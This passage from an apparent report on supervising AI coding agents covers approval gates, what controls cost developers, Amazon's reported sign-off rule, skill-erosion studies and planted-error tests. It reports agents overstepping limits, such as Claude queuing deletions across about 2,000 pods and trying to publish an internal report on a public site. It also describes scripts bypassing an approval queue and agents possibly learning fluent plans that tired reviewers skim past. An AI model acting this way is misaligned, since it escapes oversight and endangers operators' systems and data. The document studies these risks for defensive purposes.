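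Jarmak found a similar weakness in a queue meant to hold agents' actions until a person approved them. Scripts could bypass the queue because parts of the system were missing. A team can look for such bypasses in an isolated copy of its system. The reviewer refuses a change, and the team then disables each part of the approval gate in turn and checks whether the change goes through.

Time is harder to judge from records. Bashi AI's engineers typically gave six or seven approvals on the days they reviewed. Manji presents a pull request with 922 changed lines as close to typical of the agent-marked changes they approved, so six or seven of that size would add up to roughly 6,000 lines in a day. One engineer reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". That may be sensible, but a company shouldn't later hold the engineer responsible for a line that the engineer had no time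 to read because of the workload the company set.

How well a reviewer understands a change depends partly on what they can access. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or unusual values. A reviewer who isn't allowed to see realistic customer accounts can't easily test the export repair this way.

A reviewer's position in the company also affects how free they are to refuse. Of the 192 merges that rested on an engineer's approval, 185 came from the account of Manji, who managed both engineers. The engineers did sometimes object, and reviewers requested changes on about 5% of pull requests after the team introduced the gate. The study can't show whether the engineers would have objected more often to a peer's work. Separation of duties provides less protection if the second person depends on the first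 for pay or promotion.

Jarmak cites Ben Green, who compared 41 government oversight policies with studies of how people work with computers and concluded that people generally couldn't perform the functions those policies assigned to them. Jarmak thinks oversight is more likely to work in code review, because a reviewer can test a change before it is merged, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on accountability for software agents.

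Jarmak observes that after an incident, organisations often blame whoever approved the action, watched the system or was on call. If that person couldn't have prevented the harm, the organisation can either give the role the access, tools and time it lacks or move the responsibility to someone who already has them. If an agent may restart services without asking, the person who granted that permission should answer for the first restart, not the on-call engineer.

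## What the controls cost developers

Giving reviewers enough time to refuse a change leaves them less time for other work. Developers also lose time to approval prompts, queues and blocked actions. This lost time affects safety as well as productivity, because developers can often turn off or work around a control that takes up too much of their day.

### Kinds of burden and how to measure them

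Approval prompts can interrupt developers while they are concentrating on other work. A team can count prompts per hour of agent work from its session logs and estimate how long people take to answer and return to their work. Bowley writes in *Findings from DX's 2025 report* that meetings, interruptions, review delays and waits for automated tests take up more of developers' time than AI saves. Oversight causes only some of those delays, so a team needs its own figures before attributing lost time to the controls.

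Waiting for approval is a separate burden, which a team can measure as the time between a request and a decision. DORA, a research programme on software delivery at Google Cloud, suggests recording how long changes wait for people outside the team and for reviewers within it (DORA's *Streamlining change approval*). If a change waits six hours, its developer can work on something else and loses only the time it takes to pick the change up again. Customers also wait longer for the change.

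Limits and automated checks sometimes block harmless actions. To find the share of harmless actions blocked, someone has to review the blocked actions and judge which were harmless, because a simple count would also include blocks that prevented harm, such as a damaging deletion.

Someone also has to maintain the permission rules, firewall lists and test accounts. A team can record how many hours this takes and how many exceptions developers request.

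Review takes time from everyone, but senior staff may do more of it. A team average wouldn't show this, so the team should record review hours by seniority.

Figures on the controls' burden to developers are misleading without the share of sessions run with the controls off. If the number of prompts falls by half, the team may have written better rules, or developers may have turned the prompts off.

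### One team's week

Suppose a team has two senior developers and six junior or mid-level ones, who each work 40 hours a week. Of its 100 agent sessions in one week, 48 used approval prompts, 37 used an automated check and 15 used neither. All of these figures are invented, as are those in the table:

| Burden | What the team recorded | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 960 prompts (12 per hour), 30 seconds each | 8 hours |
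| Waiting | 30 pull requests waited 6 hours on average and took 20 minutes each to pick up again | 10 hours |
| Harmless actions blocked | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%), 15 minutes each to resolve | 1 hour |
| Upkeep | 6 exceptions requested, plus changes to the rules | 3 hours |
| Review | 30 reviews, 30 minutes each | 15 hours |
| **Total** | | **37 hours** |

The total is about 12% of the team's 320 working hours. The seniors did 16 of the 30 reviews, so each spent four hours on review, while the others averaged a little over one. The 15 sessions without prompts or checks added no time for interruptions or blocked actions. If everyone worked that way, the team would appear less burdened but would also be less protected.

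Removing prompts can increase the time developers spend on review. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of Claude Code's auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though some of them may have been more productive already. If the invented team dropped its prompts and its output grew by that much, it would spend eight fewer hours answering prompts and nearly four more hours on review.

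### How burden weakens a control

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 suggest that many developers avoid approval prompts. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 49.5% had written their own rule letting shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

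Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed prompts or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. These figures are good evidence that prompts cause friction, but weaker evidence that skipping them is dangerous. A developer who chooses not to be asked again about running tests is probably making a sensible choice, and prompts may add little in an isolated environment with no production passwords. The 62% also includes users who bypassed prompts or opted out only once. Anthropic did not report users' reasons.

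According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Auto mode suspends very broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer who switches to Manual mode for a risky change, expecting more control, might therefore have commands run with neither a prompt nor a check. A company that relies on Manual mode for such work should find and remove these rules first.

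Other burdens can weaken controls in less visible ways. If approval takes days, developers may combine several changes into one request, which is harder to review. If a check often blocks harmless work, they may ask for a much wider exception than they need. A senior developer with too many requests may start approving them without reading closely, much as Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. In each case, the team's figures could improve because it would record fewer requests, fewer blocks or faster reviews.

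### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a single week. During one of them, customers could not check out or see their account details for about six hours, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, wrote for a meeting on 10 March.

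Amazon's note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked it to AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. The newspaper saw two versions of the note, and the reference to AI had been removed from the later one before the meeting.

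Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

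A wider policy may explain part of the disagreement. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites internal documents in which Treadwell announced temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to important changes. The practices covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Amazon could have introduced extra checks for all changes to those systems without a special rule for engineers who use AI. But the sign-off sentence in the note refers specifically to AI-assisted changes, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether Amazon ever put that requirement into effect.

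If the other developers on the invented team used AI for every pull request, such a rule would send all 30 reviews to the two seniors and raise each senior's review time from four hours a week to seven and a half. That much AI use is realistic, because DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI adoption among developers is approaching 100%. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes would therefore cover most work and do little to separate a spelling correction from a change to the payment system.

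Senior engineers may already lose more time than junior developers to correcting AI's work. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30% of seniors said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. Seniors also shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-generated code, so some of them may have had more to fix. The survey collected opinions and did not measure repair time.

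PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* argues that the rule would add work for a team greatly reduced by more than 30,000 layoffs since October 2025. But Roytburg says the October cuts, nearly half of that total, fell mostly on middle managers, so the number of layoffs doesn't show how many senior engineers remain to review code.

Some evidence supports giving AI-written changes extra attention. A CodeRabbit analysis of 470 public pull requests, cited by Nolan, found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, and its count doesn't show how many of the issues would have caused an outage. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, says the right standard for AI code is the human error rate. By that standard, a company should base the sign-off on how likely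 a change is to fail and how much damage it could do, with AI's involvement as one piece of evidence.

The rule might not even have covered the incident that Amazon described. A senior engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date could have caught the bad advice, but only if the engineer making the change had asked for a sign-off. That engineer might not have considered the change "AI-assisted", because AI had written none of its code.

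### What DORA found about approval from outside the team

Long before coding agents, many companies required a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team, to approve releases. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, examined this practice using survey data from 2014 to 2017, as Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* recounts. Teams that needed outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed no less often than those of other teams.

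DORA's 2019 research also found that heavy outside approval slowed delivery, but found no evidence that it reduced failures. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often. If a board meets once a week and a team makes ten changes in that time, all ten may reach customers together. When something breaks, the team has to work out which of the ten caused it.

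These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way. Octopus Deploy notes that companies sometimes set up boards after repeated failed deployments. Boards would then be more common where changes already fail often, which could hide a real benefit. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management is strongly correlated with better availability, but that sending every change to a board is not. The evidence is therefore strongest against putting all changes through the same heavy process.

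Boards may also reject few changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of financial firms in which boards approved over 90% of major changes, and some rejected none during 2019. Teams may prepare a change better when they know a board will examine it, so, as with approval prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

DORA recommends replacing outside approval with peer review inside the team, backed by automated tests and monitoring. A senior engineer on the same team usually knows the code better than an outside board does, so DORA's findings aren't direct evidence against Amazon's reported rule. But waiting for two senior engineers can still delay changes as much as waiting for a weekly meeting.

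DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. Respondents who used and trusted AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, meaning more failed releases and unplanned repairs. They reported about as much friction and burnout as other respondents. DORA suggests that friction moves from writing code to deciding what to ask AI for and checking the result.

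DORA placed 17% of its survey respondents in a group it calls "constrained by process". They had stable systems but reported high burnout, high friction and little valuable output. Another 40% were in two groups that were both fast and stable, but the survey doesn't show that a constrained team could achieve the same by removing its approvals.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) relies on the 2025 survey for these effects. It warns that AI-generated code can overwhelm manual review and says that testing and change approval must scale with the volume of code. DORA calls the extra checking a "verification tax" and expects the increased instability to be temporary. But its 2024 and 2025 surveys both linked AI use with more instability, so it's too early to assume that the problem will pass.

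The newer findings compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, so they don't show whether outside approval works any better for agents' changes than it did for human ones. They do show a problem with the older advice, which relied on peers to review changes quickly. The company that He and colleagues studied could not keep reviews quick as its output grew. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose 98% and review time rose 91%, while the organisations' overall delivery measures stayed flat. If approval moves from a board to a colleague who has no time to review, changes may still have to wait.

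### Losses that nobody sees

A company that asks only its developers whether a control is worthwhile will hear more about its drawbacks than its benefits, because developers notice every prompt but nobody experiences the outage that a refusal prevented.

Suppose the invented team's time costs $100 an hour. The 37 hours a week it spends on the controls then cost $185,000 over 50 working weeks. If the controls prevent a $500,000 loss once every two years on average, they are worth $250,000 a year. But if such losses occur at random, a team without the controls would still have a 61% chance of avoiding one in a given year, so a manager who removed them and saw no incident for a year would have learned little about whether they were worth keeping.

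An automated check at least leaves a record of what it blocked. Anthropic describes an internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic chose these examples, so they don't show how often the check prevents serious harm, but without a record, users might never have known they avoided these losses.

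DORA found no evidence in its 2025 data that instability did less harm where people used AI more. It was testing a version of the argument that teams can accept more failures if AI lets them repair faults faster. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. Removing a control can therefore add to developers' burden if repairs later take up the time they saved.

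This is a good reason to accept some friction, but it could justify almost any control, so the team should compare each control's cost with the losses it prevents. The team's prompts cost about $40,000 a year. If they prevented only 5% of the expected loss, or $12,500, the team would do better to replace them, even though its controls as a whole were worth the money. The team could estimate the prompts' share by planting known-bad requests and recording which control stops each one.

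### Lowering the cost without lowering the protection

Developers shouldn't each have to design their own limits for agents. A platform team, which maintains shared tools for other developers, can supply ready-made isolated environments and restricted accounts so agents can work with few prompts. DORA has long recommended building security controls into the platform instead of checking them by hand for each change. It reports that 90% of organisations have adopted platform engineering, so many companies already have a team that could do this.

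Shared settings can also reduce maintenance work. If 20 teams each spend three hours a week maintaining similar rules, the company spends 60 hours a week on them, and a platform team could probably do most of that work once. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on manually maintained lists of permitted commands. A mistake in shared settings affects everyone who uses them, so the platform team should test each change on a few teams first.

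A team can also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. In the 48 sessions that used prompts, the invented team could have developers approve one plan per session and leave individual commands to enforced limits and the automated check. At five minutes per plan, approvals would take four hours instead of eight, and developers would spend ten times as long on each decision. Releases should stay small even when the decisions are larger. For example, the team could approve the whole plan for the export repair at once but release the new query, the file format and the deletion of old files separately.

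The invented team also spends more time on waiting and review than on prompts. DORA advises detecting high-risk changes early and giving them additional scrutiny. For example, a senior developer might review changes to customer data while a colleague reviews a correction to the help page. This would take less of the senior developers' time than a rule that sends them every change made with AI.

Developers need a fast, easy-to-find way to get exceptions. The company should publish who can grant them and measure how long approval takes, including at night. DORA's 2019 research found that teams performed better when people clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the company kept its formal process. DORA also recommends making the normal process quick enough for emergencies, so that developers don't have to choose between following the rules and restoring service.

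Developers should have a say in the rules because they usually find out first when a rule blocks harmless work. Each rule could have a named owner who must answer proposed changes within, say, a week and explain any refusal. A developer proposing a change can supply the blocked command, the time lost and a safer alternative.

Temporary rules also need an end date, as in Amazon's reported 90-day reset. On that date, the rule's owner would have to review what it had stopped and how much time it had taken up, then decide whether to keep, narrow or remove it.

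## Keeping people able to understand and intervene

A developer may have the authority to refuse an agent's change but be unable to tell whether they should. To supervise an agent repairing an export button, for example, they need to understand the system, including where the export gets its data, who uses the files and what the agent has already changed. They also need recent practice repairing similar code, and enough time to compare the agent's proposal with what they know.

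Delegation can reduce developers' knowledge of the code, their skill at repairing it and the time they have to review changes. When an agent traces a faulty query in an export, for example, the developer loses a chance to learn how the export works and to practise for harder repairs. Agents also produce more changes, leaving less time to review each one, as happened at a company studied by He and colleagues, where each reviewer's load doubled. Developers who know less about the code need more time for each review, which makes the shortage worse.

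### How supervising agents could weaken the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They say agents need a supervisor because they can combine actions in too many ways for anyone to test them all in advance, so someone has to judge some of them while the agent works. That job usually falls to the user, who is also trying to finish a task.

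Agents produce reasoning, plans, commands and results faster than a person can read them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. People also find it hard to switch from quick judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task, so they may not slow down for the one action that needs it.

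Over time, users get less practice at solving problems themselves. Beginners may never acquire the skill, and experts may lose it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with Bainbridge's argument that plant operators were least prepared to take over when their intervention mattered most.

They then describe a possible feedback loop. AI developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve any plan with a fluent explanation, their approvals reward fluency whether or not the plan is sound. Later agents might produce plans that are easier to skim, and users would then check them even less.

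The evidence weakens as the argument proceeds. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports the claim that people approve too readily. As evidence of long-term skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on self-reports and on research into other kinds of work, including a study of brain activity during essay writing. They present the feedback loop as a risk but have not tested whether it occurs.

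Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. This shows that supervising an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation can be wrong and that checking it takes the same skills that users may be losing. They also doubt that training agents on people's preferences will make supervision unnecessary, because the agents would learn from approvals by people who had missed errors.

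### Learning a library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial connected with Anthropic, tested whether AI help reduces what programmers learn. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions, and half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

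The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin report this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. If the assistant had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. People with the assistant weren't significantly faster on average, but all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

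The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test a skill that supervisors need when an agent's code fails. People without the assistant ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more. They also watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways in which people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
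|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

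Access to the assistant probably lowered the average score, since it was randomly assigned. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the result doesn't show that asking follow-up questions raised anyone's score. The two who scored 86% may simply have been more curious or capable.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in about half an hour, not whether experienced developers lose skills over years. Shen and Tamkin's trial did not include an agent, but they suspect that agents reduce learning even more than chat assistants because users spend less time working out what to ask.

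### Understanding code that an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two AI tools and gave them 50 minutes to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One tool was an agent that edited the student's code. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

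The agent's users completed the first task faster and more accurately. Everyone then answered questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from the extracts in the questions:

| Task in the quiz | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise which of two equivalent extracts came from their code | 59% | 96% |
| Explain the purpose of an extract | 63% | 86% |
| Select the names and elements in their code | 70% | 79% |
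| Predict how a change would affect the web page | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would get 50% on the recognition questions, so agent users did only slightly better than chance. But reviewers don't usually have to remember code, because they can open the file. Predicting the effect of a change is closer to what they do, and the groups scored about the same on that. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved without understanding the code.

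Students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own code, and everyone had to use the restricted chatbot. The agent group's earlier advantage largely disappeared. In a summary model that adjusted for background skill, the former agent users met 3.8 percentage points more of the requirements, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points worse to 24 points better.

That small difference may be the net result of two larger effects that nearly cancel out. In the model, better starting code was associated with a gain of 17.7 points, and weaker comprehension with a loss of 20.4. Neither factor accounted for the remaining 6.5 points. Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the tool but not students' comprehension, so the model can't establish that weaker comprehension caused the loss. If it did, a developer could receive good code from an agent and still have trouble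 changing it when the agent was unavailable.

Finished work may also no longer show who has the skill to supervise. Students with stronger backgrounds did better on the first task when they used a chatbot, but background made little difference to the result when they used an agent. Stronger students in the agent group still understood their code better. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) makes a related argument using the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site. Two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one used it to add to their practice and the other used it to avoid practising. Yao found patterns consistent with the idea that supervised contests that ban AI admit the first kind of programmer and screen out the second.

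Students in Balepur's study generally recognised when they understood their code poorly, but those who used an agent still preferred it. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, by contrast, people were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Developers may therefore be better at judging whether they understand code than whether it is correct. The students were building a small game that they had no reason to maintain, so professionals might take more care with code they expect to support.

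### When someone else has to change the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), which He and colleagues cite, found no sign that AI help made code harder to maintain. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase, without AI.

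The second group of developers took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the original author had used AI. Borg and colleagues can't rule out small differences. They ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were widespread and when developers wrote more of their own code.

This result is compatible with the student experiment because the two studies measured different things. Borg's second group was always new to the code, so the experiment tested how easily a newcomer could work with it. Balepur and colleagues tested how well the person who produced the code understood it. An agent could repair the export query in well-organised code that a new colleague can follow, while the developer who requested the repair knows little about it. The team would then have nobody who already understood the code, which matters most when a fault at 2 a.m. leaves no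 time to study it.

None of these experiments followed developers at work for months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure what people learn but include few participants, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across the workforce.

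### A healthcare platform built without software training

Some people who direct agents never had software skills. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator without formal software training who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The practice used it in its daily operations to handle scheduling and payroll and to help staff with notes. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

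She couldn't usefully review the code line by line, so she described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach before it wrote anything. After the project's tests and a review by a separate agent, she tried the change in a private staging environment. Nothing reached production without her approval, and the agents had no access to production data. She also decided which lessons from one session the agents would carry into later ones.

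In staging, she could open a page, try a task and judge whether the result was what she wanted. This takes knowledge of the work more than knowledge of code. Anthropic found something similar in its study of Claude Code sessions. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. Knowledge of the task made a larger difference. Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

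But Anthropic counted a success as verified if, for example, the tests passed or the user said they were satisfied. Neither would reveal a fault that the user couldn't see and the tests didn't cover. The healthcare operator couldn't tell by looking at the platform whether its backups were usable or an audit had finished. She relied on other software to check, and it misled her several times.

Some backup monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if three of ten checks had stopped running and the other seven passed, it would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

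The operator learned not to trust a test "just because it passes", so she had agents recreate particular faults to confirm that the tests would fail. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with security guidance she had not used to create them, and found they covered 69 of 84 items (82%). This shows that she had considered most of the recognised concerns, but not that each check worked or that the platform was secure.

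The case shows that someone who can't read the code can still control which features reach production, but not that this control is enough for a healthcare system. Ferris and Bonilla did not compare the platform's defects with those of professionally built software, and the operator was describing a process she had created. The routine review agents used the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems it did.

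A direct test can reveal some hidden properties. For example, the operator could have someone restore a backup to a separate machine and check that last week's appointments are there. But to think of this test, she would have to know that a monitor can report success when no usable backup exists. An experienced engineer would be more likely to suspect this, so periodic review by an outside engineer could be valuable even if the operator still made every approval decision.

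### Specifications and explanations

A developer can stay involved by writing down, before the agent starts, what a change must do, such as which orders an exported file should contain. This requires them to think about who uses the file. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that people record their own view before seeing an agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor their judgement.

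Evidence that this preserves understanding is limited. In Balepur's experiment, agent users who translated requirements into technical instructions averaged 74% on comprehension, compared with 65% for those who pasted in the requirements. Only nine people gave technical instructions, and they may have understood more from the start. Balepur and colleagues leave open whether approving an agent's plan helps. The healthcare operator approved plans throughout, but nobody measured whether this affected her understanding.

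A team can also require developers to explain a change before merging it. This may help, since people who asked the assistant about its code scored high, but Shen and Tamkin did not test such a rule. An explanation is poor evidence of understanding if the agent wrote it. A colleague could instead ask one or two questions for the developer to answer without AI, such as what would happen to the export if two customers had the same company name. These conversations could also bring back some of the mentoring that developers say code review has lost.

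Reid and colleagues propose a similar test for reviewers. A company would periodically ask reviewers to reconstruct work that agents had completed, including what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. It would record how accurate the reviewers were and how long they took. Reid and colleagues report no results from this test.

Clicking through an agent's edits probably isn't enough to understand the code. In Balepur's study, students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on comprehension, while those who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. Both groups scored below the average for people who had written their own code, though the file-by-file group had only seven students.

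### Working without the agent

Unaided work has the best experimental support of these measures, at least for learning something new. People learned more without AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial, and students understood more when they had to write the code. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants who requested AI help performed worse once it was no longer available, and they requested it more often when access cost less. Those who asked for help may have differed from the others, so this result is weaker evidence that using AI caused the worse performance.

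None of these studies measured how much unaided work an experienced developer needs to stay competent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular exercises and rotating people between assisted and unassisted work. Reid and colleagues would reserve some decisions for people, partly to keep them practised. If each of the eight developers on the invented team in the previous section worked without AI for two hours a week, the total would be 16 hours a week, or 5% of the team's working time.

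People told to work without AI may not comply. In one pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants assigned to do so used AI anyway, and in another pilot about 25% did, despite clearer warnings. They were paid by the task and had little reason to care about learning Trio. A developer facing a deadline might do the same, so a company that wants unaided practice has to reduce developers' other work to give them time for it.

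Repairing small faults by hand in the systems they may have to rescue would prepare on-call engineers better than correcting spelling on the help page, which would do little to prepare them for a failed export. The agent could be available afterwards to check their repairs.

### Rehearsing failures

Teams can run practice incidents on a deliberately broken copy of the system, both to train engineers and to test how they take over from an agent. Engineers could practise diagnosis by working without the agent. If an engineer struggles, the team can see whether they lacked knowledge, access or time.

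The healthcare operator's deliberate faults tested her software checks, not her own ability to respond. Ferris and Bonilla showed that such faults can expose a check that doesn't work, but they did not measure whether rehearsals help people handle real incidents. In the student experiment, people who understood their code better also extended it more successfully, but this is only indirect evidence that rehearsals help. A company could test this by comparing how quickly engineers who had and hadn't rehearsed repaired unfamiliar faults in later exercises. Repeating the same fault would mostly test whether they remembered the answer.

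### Testing people with planted errors

Planted errors can measure whether reviewers are paying attention. In an experiment, Anthropic showed that this method works for approval prompts, but did not test whether it makes people more careful. Mitchell and colleagues propose treating missed errors as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, different work or more training. They also suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time on each decision while approving just as many.

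A planted error must never reach customers. For a code review, the team could insert the error into a separate copy of the change and prevent anyone from merging that copy. For the export repair, the error might be a query that selects orders by company name instead of customer number. The tests would pass, so to catch the error a reviewer would have to know that two customers can share a name.

Small samples make individual scores unreliable. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. It is therefore better to combine results across a team and compare types of error. If most reviewers miss the mistake about company names, they probably need to learn how customer accounts work.

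Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then focus on spotting planted errors, or reject sound changes more often to protect their scores. A team can reduce these risks by telling reviewers that tests occur, counting mistaken rejections as well as missed errors, and keeping individual results out of pay decisions.

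## Which work stays with people, and who decides

Developers keep their skills only if their jobs still include work that uses them. Managers usually decide which tasks go to agents, how many people remain and what those people may refuse. The developers who have to oversee the agents may have little say in these decisions.

### Empowered or replaced

An agent empowers people if they set its goals, can reject its work, and can take on problems they previously lacked the time or skill to solve. It replaces them if their tasks or jobs disappear, or if they stay only to approve its output. A developer who approves changes all day without the time or authority to reject one has been replaced in this sense, even though they still have a job, because the same code would reach customers without them.

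The same tool can do either, depending on how the company uses the time it saves. Suppose agents save each of the eight developers on the invented team ten hours a week, for a total of 80 hours, or two full-time jobs. The company could keep all eight and let them spend the time on neglected faults and on asking the finance team what it needs from the export file. It could cut two jobs and expect the same output from six people. Or it could keep everyone and raise the output target until the extra changes use up the 80 hours. Nobody would lose a job then, but reviewers might only have time to approve changes without checking them properly.

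A junior developer who builds a whole feature with an agent takes on broader work, but may miss the small repairs that would have taught them how the system works.

### The Human Agency Scale

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, developed the Human Agency Scale to describe how much human involvement a task needs. Unlike an autonomy level, it rates the task itself. The examples below are illustrations:

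| Level | Human involvement | Possible example from the export repair |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own. | Tidying the layout of the code |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best work. | Writing a test for an empty file |
| H3 | The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone. | Tracing the cause of the fault |
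| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task. | Deciding which orders belong in the file |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement. | Negotiating a new file format with the finance team |

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations chose a level of human involvement for 844 tasks from their own jobs. A group of 52 AI experts did the same, based on what agents could do at the time. The two groups agreed on 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5%, and the experts chose a higher level for the remaining tasks, about a quarter.

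The experts rated computer programmers' tasks mostly H1 and IT project managers' tasks mostly H4. The programmer rating doesn't cover all of software development, because the US job classification lists systems architects and software testers separately. Across all occupations, workers most often preferred H3. For 46.1% of tasks, their average rating of how much they wanted an AI system to do the whole task was above the midpoint.

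Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level of collaboration workers wanted, but the question asked how much "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who chose H4 may have doubted the agent's ability rather than wanted to keep the task. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agents have improved since early 2025, so experts might now rate more tasks H1.

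Workers' wishes seem to have little influence on which agents companies build. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator with the tasks their products could perform. In 41% of the matches, workers had little desire to automate the task. Start-ups that sell to employers have more reason to ask what managers will buy than what workers want.

### What developers keep for themselves

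Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience. The 11 observed developers whose work involved more than debugging controlled the design by writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's. Two had plans of 70 or more steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time.

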